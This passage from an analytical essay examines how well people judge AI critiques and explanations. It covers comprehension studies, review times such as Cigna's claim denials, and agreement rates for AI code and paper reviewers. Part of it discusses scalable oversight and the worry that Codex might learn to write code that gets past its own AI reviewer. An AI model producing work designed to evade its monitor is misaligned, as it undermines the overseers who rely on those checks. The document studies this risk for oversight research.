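The drop in ratings doesn't measure exactly how far people overestimated themselves, because the second rating is also a self-report. A hard task can lower people's opinion of their knowledge in general. In *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings*, people rated their knowledge higher after an easy quiz and lower after a hard one, while a control group's ratings didn't change. Some of Rozenblit and Keil's participants may have become too modest after struggling with the can opener. But when a person's rating dropped, at least one of her two ratings must have been wrong, since she hadn't forgotten how a can opener works between giving them.

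### Judging one's own reading

Educational psychologists check people's judgements of their own understanding more directly. They ask people to read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then take a test on each. They correlate each reader's ratings with her test scores. A correlation of 1 means her ratings put the texts in the same order as her scores, and 0 means her ratings didn't predict which texts she would score higher on.

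In a 2020 meta-analysis, Prinz and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.24 between how well readers thought they had understood texts and how well they had understood them, when the readers had no special help. This correlation is often measured with gamma, which is the share of pairs of texts that a reader ranks in the right order minus the share she ranks in the wrong order, leaving out ties. A gamma of 0.24 means that she ranks about 62% of the pairs correctly and about 38% incorrectly. If evaluators were equally accurate about critiques, one who said she understood the first critique better than the second would be right about 62% of the time.

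The correlation measures only how accurately a reader ranks the texts. If she expects to score 90% on one text and 80% on another, but scores 40% and 30%, she has ranked them correctly and is still far too confident.

Readers judge their own comprehension badly partly because they have to infer it from cues, as the psychologist Koriat argued in 1997. Some cues come from making sense of the text, such as whether its parts fit together or whether the reader can summarise it later. Others are shortcuts, such as how easily the text reads, how familiar the topic is and how interesting it seems. These shortcuts often mislead, and ease of reading is probably a particularly poor guide to whether one has understood an AI's critique. A language model writes as smoothly about a bug it has invented as about a real one, so an evaluator who relies on fluency will feel that she understood nearly everything.

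Familiarity can also mislead people. The evaluator who mistook CriticGPT's comment for a warning about the ".." attack recognised a topic she knew well. She probably felt more confident than a beginner would have, but she was wrong about the reason.

People may also be judging how well they remember a text rather than how well they understand it. In *The effects of comprehension-test expectancies on metacomprehension accuracy*, Griffin, Wiley and Thiede compared readers who expected different kinds of test. Readers who expected a memory test, or who were told nothing about the test, were better at predicting what they would remember. An evaluator who is asked only "Did you understand this critique?" is in the same position as the readers who were told nothing. If she remembers that startswith() is insecure and commonpath() is better, she may well answer "yes".

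However, this record may understate how well people can judge their own understanding. *Metacomprehension*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, accepts that two decades of research found poor accuracy, but argues that the usual method may lower accuracy and presents evidence that people can be highly accurate under a different one.

### More confidence and about the same accuracy

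Several AI experiments from 2026 asked people how an explanation had affected them, and two also tested how well those people judged. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a slightly changed question. In one of the paper's illustrations, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants made each prediction first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and later with it.

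This is a good test of whether people understood the model, because understanding includes being able to handle a changed case. With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, when guessing would give 50%. Each accuracy figure covers about 700 predictions, so the improvement is about 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

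The gain was small on average but varied with the type of new question. Accuracy rose most, from 76% to 82%, when the new question came with a supporting fact. People did worst when the new question reversed an assumption in the old one. They got 36% of those questions right without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The explanations often didn't mention the condition that had changed.

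In other cases an explanation led a participant to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant reasoned that GPT-4 had already compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and so would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive without being diagnostic. Part of the rise in confidence may also have come from seeing the same questions twice, because no group answered them twice without seeing explanations.

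Recchia and colleagues' participants showed a similar pattern when they grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them online.

### What people called helpful

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited about 125 people who had finished secondary school and gave each one eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an AI model's answer, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants had to say which answers were right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Few of them could solve the problems themselves, but they knew enough science to follow an explanation.

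One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The first was the model's full reasoning trace, which is the text it produces while working towards an answer. The second was a summary of that trace. A different model wrote the other two afterwards, one arguing that the answer was right and the other arguing both for and against it. People who saw an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

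| What people saw | Rated helpful | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not asked | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 83% | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 72% | 68% | 47% | 21 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64% | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Full reasoning | 57% | 75% | 54% | 21 points |

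People found the one-sided arguments the most helpful and the full reasoning the least helpful, but they told right answers from wrong ones better with the full reasoning. The one-sided arguments came from a model that had not produced the answer, so they could offer only a guess at how the first model had reached it. In 83% of cases, people still said the arguments had helped them understand how the first model reached its answer.

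Palod and colleagues conclude that only explanations arguing both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations made people accept answers whether or not they were right. Their figures support a weaker claim. The two-sided explanations were the only ones that clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group and no more wrong ones, and their H − F was as high as that of people who saw the two-sided explanations. Each H and F rests on only about 100 judgements, so none of these differences is certain.

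We learn more from the ratings by comparing the cases in which people called an explanation helpful with those in which they didn't. We can use the published percentages to calculate how many right and wrong answers people accepted in each group.

| Explanation | Rated helpful: right and wrong answers accepted | Rated unhelpful: right and wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the answer | 79% and 60% | 50% and 50% |
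| Arguments for and against | 73% and 45% | 52% and 50% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 83% and 71% | 32% and 18% |
| Full reasoning | 89% and 84% | 53% and 22% |

When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted almost every answer, including 84% of the wrong ones. When they found it unhelpful, they became suspicious and accepted only 22% of the wrong answers. They then judged 67% of all the answers correctly, the best result in this table.

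When people saw arguments both for and against an answer, their helpfulness ratings tracked how well they judged it. Those who found the arguments helpful were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who found them unhelpful, who did little better than guessing. This may be because a reader can't find a two-sided explanation helpful just by going along with it, since she has to decide which argument is stronger.

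People who judged an answer correctly were 1.17 times as likely to have called the two-sided arguments helpful as people who judged it wrongly. For the full reasoning, this likelihood ratio was 0.82, so a "helpful" rating was slight evidence that the person had got the answer wrong. Both ratios are so close to 1 that chance could explain the difference, and a researcher who saw only the ratings would have learnt very little about who had judged correctly.

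### Asking about understanding without testing it

Some studies measure the feeling of having understood but don't compare it with anything. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to show what influenced an AI system's prediction. Participants saw each chart once by itself and once with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01, and almost all of that increase was statistically associated with the increase in perceived understanding.

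That statement was the only measure of understanding. Participants answered no questions about the charts, though such questions would have been easy to write. For example, one chart was a heatmap of a circuit board, and the explanation said that yellow areas show where the AI found something unusual, but not why or what kind of defect it was. An experimenter could have asked whether a yellow area means that a component is missing.

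Two results suggest that the ratings partly measured something other than comprehension. The published averages imply that the explanations raised ratings by about 0.3 points among the 53 participants who failed at least one check of their attention or honesty, compared with 0.38 among the 75 who passed every check. The explanations also added several paragraphs to each page, yet people spent only about 5% longer on it, a difference that may be due to chance. They may have spent less time puzzling over the chart, or they may have skimmed the text and felt better because it was there.

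On the other hand, people gave their lowest ratings to a dense chart that plots every case in a dataset as a coloured dot and their highest to a short biography with the influential words highlighted. So they noticed which displays were hard. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have produced either real understanding or an "illusion" of it, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

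*Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* also did not test participants' knowledge. Its two trials tested AI-simplified descriptions of digital treatments for insomnia and nicotine dependence, and participants answered five questions about how well they felt they understood the treatments. Their answers were consistent with each other, which makes the questions a reliable measure of that feeling, but someone who has misunderstood a treatment can also answer consistently that she understands it.

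### From explanations to critiques

All of these studies used explanations of an answer or a prediction, whereas a critique tells the reader that something is wrong. An evaluator who is too easily satisfied by an explanation will accept bad work, but if she is too easily satisfied by a critique, she may reject good work, or reject bad work for a reason she couldn't defend. A critique might also make her more careful and lead her to check the work again, which an explanation gives her less reason to do. Some critiques, like the one that asked for "principles" instead of "principals", are so short and concrete that a reader who feels she has understood them is almost always right.

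The two-sided arguments come closest to a critique, since half of each one argued against the answer. But participants judged only the answer, so the results don't show whether they understood the objection.

No experiment appears to have asked people how well they understood an AI's critiques and then tested them on the flaws. The nearest evidence is a small study by Tufano and colleagues, in which the complete review didn't make developers significantly more confident in their own reviews. Such confidence isn't the same as feeling that one has understood a critique, but the result suggests that critiques may inflate people's confidence less than explanations do.

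### When a rating carries information

An evaluator's admission that she is confused is more informative than her claim that she understood. Suppose she says "I understood" about 95% of the critiques she understands and 80% of those she doesn't. These figures are invented, but they suit someone who relies on fluency. If there was a 50% chance that she understood a particular critique, her saying "I understood" raises it to only 54%. Her saying "I didn't understand" lowers it to 20%, because she says this four times as often when it is true. A researcher should therefore take admissions of confusion seriously even if he discounts claims of understanding.

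The wording and timing of questions about understanding also matter. An evaluator can say yes to "Did you understand the critique?" because she remembers it, finds it familiar or knows the recommended repair. "Do you know which paths would get past this check?" is about the mechanism. Her rating is more informative if she gives it after trying to explain the flaw than if she gives it straight after reading.

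Ratings may be better still when people know they will have to support them right away. Before showing participants the AI's answer, Palod and colleagues asked them whether they could solve the problem, and anyone who claimed to know the answer had to write it down immediately. In the group that saw no explanations, people who claimed to know the answer judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 47% for people who said they would need more time or couldn't solve the problem.

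## Time spent reading

An evaluator can misjudge how well she understood a critique, but software can record how long she had it on her screen. Most adults read about four words a second, so a forty-word critique takes about ten seconds to read, and longer if the reader also has to look at the code. An evaluator who ticks "valid" after two seconds has not read the critique, so she can't have understood its reason from reading it.

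A short reading time rules out comprehension only if the recorded time includes every chance the reviewer had to read the critique, and only for points she didn't already know. She may have read the critique earlier in an email notification, or found the same bug herself before she saw the comment.

Long times are much harder to interpret. An evaluator could have dealt with CriticGPT's comment on the "/safedir" function in any of these ways:

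| Time on the page | What she did | Does she understand the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Skimmed the comment and saw a security warning | No |
| 10 seconds | Recognised a bug she had fixed before | Yes |
| 6 minutes | Worked out which paths get past the check | Yes |
| 6 minutes | Reread the comment several times and gave up | No |
| 6 minutes | Answered messages with the tab open, then ticked "valid" | No |
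| 6 minutes | Saw the problem at once, then wrote it up for the programmer | Yes |

A short time can also mean that the critique was clear. Nobody needs six minutes to see that "principals" should be "principles".

Suppose that 60% of evaluators who understand a critique spend more than two minutes on it, as do 50% of those who don't understand it, because confused people linger too. If there was a 50% chance that an evaluator understood the critique, learning that she took more than two minutes raises that chance to only about 55%. Even spending much longer guarantees little, since the programmers who reviewed ChatGPT's code typically took about fifty minutes per answer and still missed bugs.

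### 1.2 seconds per claim

A clear example of reviewers spending too little time comes from health insurance, where doctors approved a computer's decisions. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PXDX, a system at the American insurer Cigna that flagged claims in which the patient's diagnosis didn't match Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for a test or treatment. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

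At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have reviewed very few claims carefully. They spent a total of 100 hours on 300,000 claims. That is enough time to give a full minute to at most 2% of the claims, or ten seconds to at most 12%, even if they spent no time on the rest.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a public statement, Cigna says that the software matches codes, without AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and that medical directors review those with mismatched codes. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give a different figure. It said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage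 policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

How long a review needs to take depends on what the reviewer has to decide. A doctor who knows the policy might check two codes against it in a few seconds. But Cigna's letters told patients that their tests were not "medically necessary", and a doctor may need the patient's records to judge that. One patient appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test, and an outside doctor who reviewed his medical record found that the test had been necessary. If the 1.2-second figure is right, Cigna's doctors can have read such records in at most a tiny share of cases, and the list in Cigna's filing doesn't include patient records.

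Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let some of their claims proceed and dismissed others. Cigna's health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge refused to read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He did not rule on how long the doctors had spent. Two named plaintiffs were still pursuing the case in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

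### When extra time doesn't help

In a 1988 experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, people aiming for accuracy spent up to 10 seconds more studying each item than people aiming for speed, but remembered hardly any more. Metcalfe and Kornell (2003), in *The Dynamics of Learning and Allocation of Study Time*, explain that the extra time went mostly to the difficult items, and that Nelson and Leonesio called the result the "labor-in-vain effect".

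Metcalfe and Kornell found that how much extra study time helps depends on the material. They had 12 students learn Spanish words three at a time, with either 5 seconds or up to a minute for each set. With more time, recall rose by 21 percentage points for easy words, most of which resembled the English, and by 16 points for words that students could link to others they knew. For words with no such link, recall rose by only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

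A critique that depends on an unfamiliar concept may be like those last words. Someone who has never heard of an authentication tag can reread CriticGPT's comment about it for ten minutes without learning what the tag does. Looking it up would help more, although research can also make people more confident in a wrong answer, as it did for Recchia and colleagues' participants.

Long reading times may even indicate poor understanding. Metcalfe and Kornell cite a review of 46 experimental conditions. In 35 of them, people spent the most time on the items that were hardest or that they thought were hardest. If evaluators do the same, the critiques they read longest will often be the ones they understand least, even if every extra minute helps a little. The pattern can reverse when time is short, because people then tend to choose easier items first. An evaluator with a long queue may therefore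 hurry through the critiques that need the most attention.

More time sometimes produces more learning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation*, told half of 62 students that people typically spent 15 seconds on each pair of words, and told the other half that people spent 5 seconds. The first group studied each pair for an average of 9.4 seconds and recalled 60% of the pairs, while the second averaged 6.7 seconds and recalled 46%. The words were familiar, so the extra study time was probably useful.

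The experiment also shows how easily people adjust their time to what they think is normal. If an employer announced that good reviewers spend a minute on each critique, reviewers would probably take longer, but some might just wait before clicking. All of these experiments tested memory for words, which is simpler than understanding why code is unsafe.

### Less time and more confidence

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* treats shorter times and higher confidence as signs that a task has become easier to judge. In the study, 32 graduates answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with increasing help. At one stage, they read two answers to a question and two critiques of those answers, then wrote their own critique and chose a final answer. The recorded time covered everything from reading to answering.

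*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* reports results for several tasks, each with 64 questions. The AI model Qwen2.5-72B wrote the answers and critiques for two of the tasks below, and other participants wrote them for the third. The last column gives the accuracy of the critiques that participants read, which is roughly what they would have scored by copying one.

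| Task | Minutes | Confidence (1–5) | Accuracy | Accuracy from copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English test, alone | 22.44 | 3.23 | 34% | – |
| English test, with AI critiques | 15.47 | 3.86 | 64% | 66% |
| Maths, alone | 23.23 | 2.19 | 44% | – |
| Maths, with AI critiques | 21.30 | 3.63 | 70% | 62% |
| Chinese reading, alone | 17.81 | 3.82 | 72% | – |
| Chinese reading, with human critiques | 10.25 | 4.08 | 84% | 79% |

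On the English test, participants took seven minutes less although they had more to read, and their accuracy nearly doubled. The critiques may have helped them check answers quickly by pointing them to the right passage, but they did no better than they would have by copying, which is also quick. Nearly all of the improvement came one stage earlier, when they saw only the AI's two answers, took 16.56 minutes and got 67% right. With the critiques, they took another minute less and got two more questions wrong.

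In maths, confidence rose much more, from 2.19 to 3.63, while the time hardly changed. Accuracy also rose, to about 8 points above what copying would have given. Participants therefore seem to have contributed something of their own, though the advantage is only five or six answers out of 64.

Time spent fell sharply in both reading tasks. It fell most in the Chinese task, yet that was the only one of the two in which participants scored higher, by about 6 points, than they would have by copying the critiques. The gaps between participants' scores and copying are small enough to be due to chance. Still, they at least bear on whether participants added anything to the critiques, while time spent does not.

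### Scrutiny counted as a cost

Companies often record review time because they want to reduce it. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PXDX cases. When engineers at Meta tested an AI tool on their colleagues, they treated longer code reviews as a harmful side effect.

Meta's tool reads a reviewer's comment on a piece of code and writes a patch, a small code change meant to fix the problem. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials in late 2024. In the first, showing the patches increased the time that code spent in review, including time waiting for a reviewer, by 5.5%. Reviewers also spent more time on the review page, though the paper gives two figures for this increase, 5.5% and 6.7%. The company calls this time "eyeball time", but a page can be open without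 anyone looking at it.

The researchers investigated why reviews took longer when more patches appeared. Engineers said they felt they had to read and vet the patches before approving the code. In the second trial, the researchers collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens, though reviewers could still open them, and review time no longer rose significantly.

Maddila and colleagues call the original increase a "regression" and the collapsed version "safe". That makes sense if the aim is to keep reviews fast, and they argue that fixing the code is the author's job anyway. But a researcher studying whether people checked the AI's work would have counted the extra time as scrutiny and seen the collapsed version as a loss.

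The trials don't show whether that scrutiny helped. Authors applied patches for 10.7% of the comments that called for a code change in the first trial and 10.5% in the second, so the reviewers' vetting seems to have made little difference to how many patches were applied, though it may have affected which ones. To find out, Meta would have had to compare how many of the applied patches were faulty in each trial.

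Falling review times are just as easy to misread, for instance as a sign of growing complacency about AI. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after AI agents began contributing code. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but much the same happened among 228 developers in projects without AI agents. Awan concludes that the change probably reflects wider trends in software development. The faster reviews may still be worse, but the agents don't seem to be the reason.

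In the same collection of projects, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved more of the agents' code over time, while reviews took longer to arrive. The paper acknowledges that the delays may reflect when developers submitted code rather than how reviewers behaved. It also had no direct measure of code quality, and approving more of the agents' work would be reasonable if the agents were getting better.

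### What reviewers looked at and ran

More detailed records can rule out some of these explanations. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combined two years of activity logs from 800 professional developers with a survey of 62. AI users said that little had changed except their productivity, but the logs showed that they wrote and edited more and switched contexts more often. Researchers can therefore use logs to correct people's accounts of what they did, though logs record only actions.

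For the "/safedir" critique, an eye tracker could show whether an evaluator looked at the startswith() line and went back to the abspath() call above it. If she never looked at either, she didn't check the critique against the code. If she looked at both for a long time, she may have been working out the flaw or just staring at unfamiliar functions. Similarly, when a critique depends on code in another file, an evaluator who neither opens that file nor already knows its contents can't have checked the reason. If she does open it, she still may not know what to look for.

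Running the code reveals more, because the reviewer has to choose what to try. Even so, the man who tried two paths and saw the function refuse both came to the wrong verdict. Trying "/safedir_old/x" would have been much better evidence that he understood, provided he thought of the path himself. CriticGPT's comment mentions similar names but gives no example, so he would have had to work out which names the check would wrongly accept. If the critic had supplied the path, he could have pasted it in and seen the function return the wrong file, but still not known why.

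## Agreement rates reported for AI reviewers in use

Companies and conferences that routinely use AI critics also publish agreement rates. These rates cover far more critiques than the experiments did, and the people who respond are often judging comments on their own work, which they know well. But responding is optional, and usually nobody knows in advance which comments are right.

Two of these critics comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announces a similar product.

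Two other AI reviewers assess scientific papers. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives authors feedback before they submit. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where an AI reviewed all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review.

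| AI reviewer | What counts as agreement | Out of what | What silence means | Check that doesn't rely on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Author changes the code | All comments | Comment was wrong, ignored or put off | Known bugs; later bug fixes (no figures) |
| OpenAI's | Positive reaction | Reactions received | Not counted | As above |
| Anthropic's | Nobody marks the finding incorrect | Findings, apparently all of them | Counts as agreement | None in the announcement |
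| Google's | Author calls the feedback helpful | Survey respondents | Not counted | 29 known errors in published papers |
| AAAI-26's | Respondent calls the reviews useful | Survey respondents | Not counted | 783 planted errors |

### Changing the code after a comment

When OpenAI's reviewer comments on a pull request, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases, often with Codex's help. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer finds problems worth acting on. They must often be right, since programmers have little reason to change code in response to comments they find useless.

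But a programmer can also hand the comment to Codex and accept whatever it returns. The same underlying model reviews and writes the code, so it would then have produced both the critique and the repair, and the programmer would only have approved the change.

A change to the code also doesn't mean that the flaw is gone. A programmer who answered CriticGPT's comment on "/safedir" by replacing startswith() with commonpath() would count as having acted on it, though the symlink vulnerability would remain. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives a similar example. A reviewer objects that a function accepts a quantity of −3 when it should accept only positive numbers. The programmer adds a check that rejects negative numbers but lets zero through, and anyone who stopped looking at that point would record a success. A later version rejects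 zero as well, but then a change to a helper function lets it back in.

Alenezi built 441 artificial cases of this kind. A rule that treated a comment as settled once the commented lines changed was wrong in 72.9% of checks where the flaw remained. The cases were designed to expose such errors, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often they happen in real projects.

Authors change nothing after almost half of the comments, but those comments aren't always wrong. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz mentions that people may ignore comments or put them off. Trębacz also thought several times that a comment was mistaken, and found out only after an hour's work that it was right. A programmer with less time would have moved on, and the correct comment would have counted as a failure in the rate.

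The reactions are harder to interpret because the post doesn't give the share of comments that got any reaction. Over 80% of the reactions were positive, but if people reacted to one comment in twenty, only about 4% of comments got a positive one.

Trębacz and colleagues also use these figures to address a bigger worry, that Codex might learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer. Authors changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The post calls the reviewer "similarly effective" on both, "suggesting that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened".

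The two percentages can't support that conclusion, because a bug the reviewer misses produces no comment. Suppose human-written code and Codex's code each contain 100 bugs, and the reviewer comments on 70 of the bugs in the human-written code and 35 of those in Codex's. If the code's authors act on half of the comments in each case, both rates are 50%, though the reviewer misses more than twice as many of Codex's bugs. The post reports that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, but gives no matching figure for human-written ones.

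A separate test in the same post measures what the reviewer misses. The team collected problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then checked whether the current reviewer also found them. The current reviewer found a large share of the serious ones, even with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. But it consistently found fewer in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as the team reduced the computation. Codex's remaining bugs may be harder to find, but this result still gives more reason for concern than the percentages do. The test also can't include any bug that both the earlier reviewer and the people overlooked.

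Trębacz and colleagues say that no clean, direct measurement exists, call their figures proxies, and acknowledge that the two kinds of pull request may differ. They also call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. In the talk, Trębacz says that people are already starting to rely on the reviewer.

They also report that fewer pull requests now need bug fixes after merging. This is the most useful kind of evidence in the post, because a bug that breaks something for users needs fixing whether or not anyone agreed with a comment. But the post gives no numbers and no comparison group, and a better code-writing model alone could have reduced the fixes.

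Developers can also test an AI reviewer on old code changes that people approved and later had to fix. According to a reader's comment on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, an AI reviewer called Sashiko caught about half the bugs in such a test. A comment is weak evidence for that figure, but the test is well designed because human reviewers had missed every bug in the set.

### Not marked incorrect

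Anthropic runs its reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests and reports that "less than 1% of findings are marked incorrect". Some reports restated this as a false-positive rate, which is a different claim. Dominguez (2026) wrote "Less than 1% are false positives" in *Anthropic Just Shipped the Code Reviewer That Catches What Humans Miss*, and BestHub's *Claude’s New Code Review Feature Uses Multiple AI Agents* cites a false-positive rate below 1% in its headline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* kept the original wording.

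The two claims are the same only if engineers judged every finding and were always right. Suppose the reviewer produced 10,000 findings and engineers marked 90 as wrong. That is 0.9% of all findings, but the announcement doesn't give the number of findings that engineers judged.

| Findings that engineers judged | Marked wrong | Share of all findings | Share of judged findings |
|---|---|---|---|
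| 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1,500 | 90 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 300 | 90 | 0.9% | 30% |

Even 6% might not be the true error rate. If engineers judged 1,500 findings, all accurately, the other 8,500 could still be all correct or all wrong, so the share of wrong findings among all 10,000 could be anything from 0.9% to 85.9%. Engineers may mark the findings that annoy them most, which would make 6% too high, or skip the ones they can't follow, which could make it too low.

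"False-positive rate" is also the wrong name. Strictly, it means the share of sound work that a reviewer flags. A reviewer that flagged 100 out of 10,000 sound pull requests would have a false-positive rate of 1%. But if it flagged only 200 pull requests in total, half of its warnings would be wrong.

Anthropic's customers can rate each finding with a thumbs up or down, but they don't have to. *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, says a thumbs down means "wrong or noisy", so a finding that was correct but trivial may also get one. The documentation doesn't say whether Anthropic's own engineers used these buttons to produce the figure of under 1%.

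People often leave no record of why they didn't act on an AI's comment. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,791 comments by AI reviewers in public Python projects. Developers never marked 15,652 of them as resolved, and only 1,056 of those, about 7%, got a reply. In a sample of the replies, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developers had chosen the design deliberately. Counting only the replies would show objections to at most 2% of all comments, although 29% were unresolved.

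Researchers who look for rejections can get very different figures. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), a study of developers' feedback to the AI reviewer CodeRabbit, reports that developers rejected 56.3% of its reviews. False positives were the reason for 43.3% of the rejections, or about 24% of the reviews. CodeRabbit may make more mistakes than Anthropic's reviewer, but the two figures were calculated too differently to show whether it does.

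Anthropic's figure is still some evidence that the reviewer didn't constantly raise obvious false alarms. If it had, Anthropic's engineers would probably have marked more than 1% of findings as wrong. Anthropic also describes a one-line change that would have broken the login system for a service. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught the problem alone, though Anthropic says it was obvious once pointed out. Agreement with a comment like that probably does reflect understanding.

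### Helpful reviews and accurate reviews

Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors before two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and surveyed them afterwards. Jayaram and colleagues report these answers:

| Survey answer | STOC (124 people) | ICML (733 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
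| Tool found a theory error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% of the STOC respondents found the feedback helpful without thinking it was mostly grounded. An author who gets ten comments can reasonably find them helpful if one exposes a broken proof, even if the other nine are mistaken. A "helpful" rating is therefore weak evidence of how many comments were right.

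The low scores for grounding also suggest that many authors checked the feedback, since someone who deferred to the tool would have had no reason to doubt it. The last row is better evidence, because it is hard to spend an hour repairing a proof without learning what was wrong with it, unless an AI makes the repair too.

The helpfulness figure for ICML is uncertain. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 869 responses, of which only 73.3% called the feedback very or mostly helpful. The extra 136 responses can't explain the difference, because leaving them out would raise 73.3% only to about 87% even if all of those people were dissatisfied. The two reports nearly match on the other questions, so one of them may have counted this answer differently or made a mistake.

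Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, reported that 97% of STOC survey respondents found the feedback helpful, counting only those who agreed to let Google publish their answers. They also say that the paper authors, as experts, could readily tell good comments from invented ones. That is plausible for people judging comments on their own proofs, but the survey didn't test it.

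Google also ran the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in their equations or proofs. It found 26 of the errors, or 89.7%, while a single request to the same AI model found 16. With only 29 errors, the tool's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. The test also used a newer model than the one whose feedback the authors had rated.

The score counts the errors the tool found but not the false ones it reported. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. Someone who runs it ten times has to sort through about 100 possible problems to find one that is real and critical. The model would eventually get a high score on known errors, but an author who accepted all of its comments would ruin the paper.

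Respondents to a voluntary survey at AAAI-26 were less enthusiastic, with 53.9% finding the AI reviews useful and 20.2% not. Authors and reviewers returned 2,009 questionnaires about AI reviews, which covered at most 9% of the papers. Respondents knew which review came from the AI, and 57.8% said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful before seeing them.

Respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors, by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors, by 0.22 points. Both can be true, since a longer and more thorough review has more chances to make both correct criticisms and mistakes. But only a person who checked the criticisms could tell which were correct, and the survey didn't record who had checked.

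Among people on the reviewing side, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Yet 46.6% thought it had found concerns that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. Some may have agreed with a concern but considered it minor, or already had a low opinion of the paper. Others may have clicked "agree" without thinking much about it. A low share of changed evaluations could therefore mean that reviewers judged independently or that they barely used the AI review.

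To test the AI itself, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 published papers. The AAAI-26 system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a model given a single simple prompt. It did worst on errors about a paper's significance, catching 44.8%. This matches the survey, where the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Opinions about a critic can therefore be accurate even when a single overall rating is uninformative.

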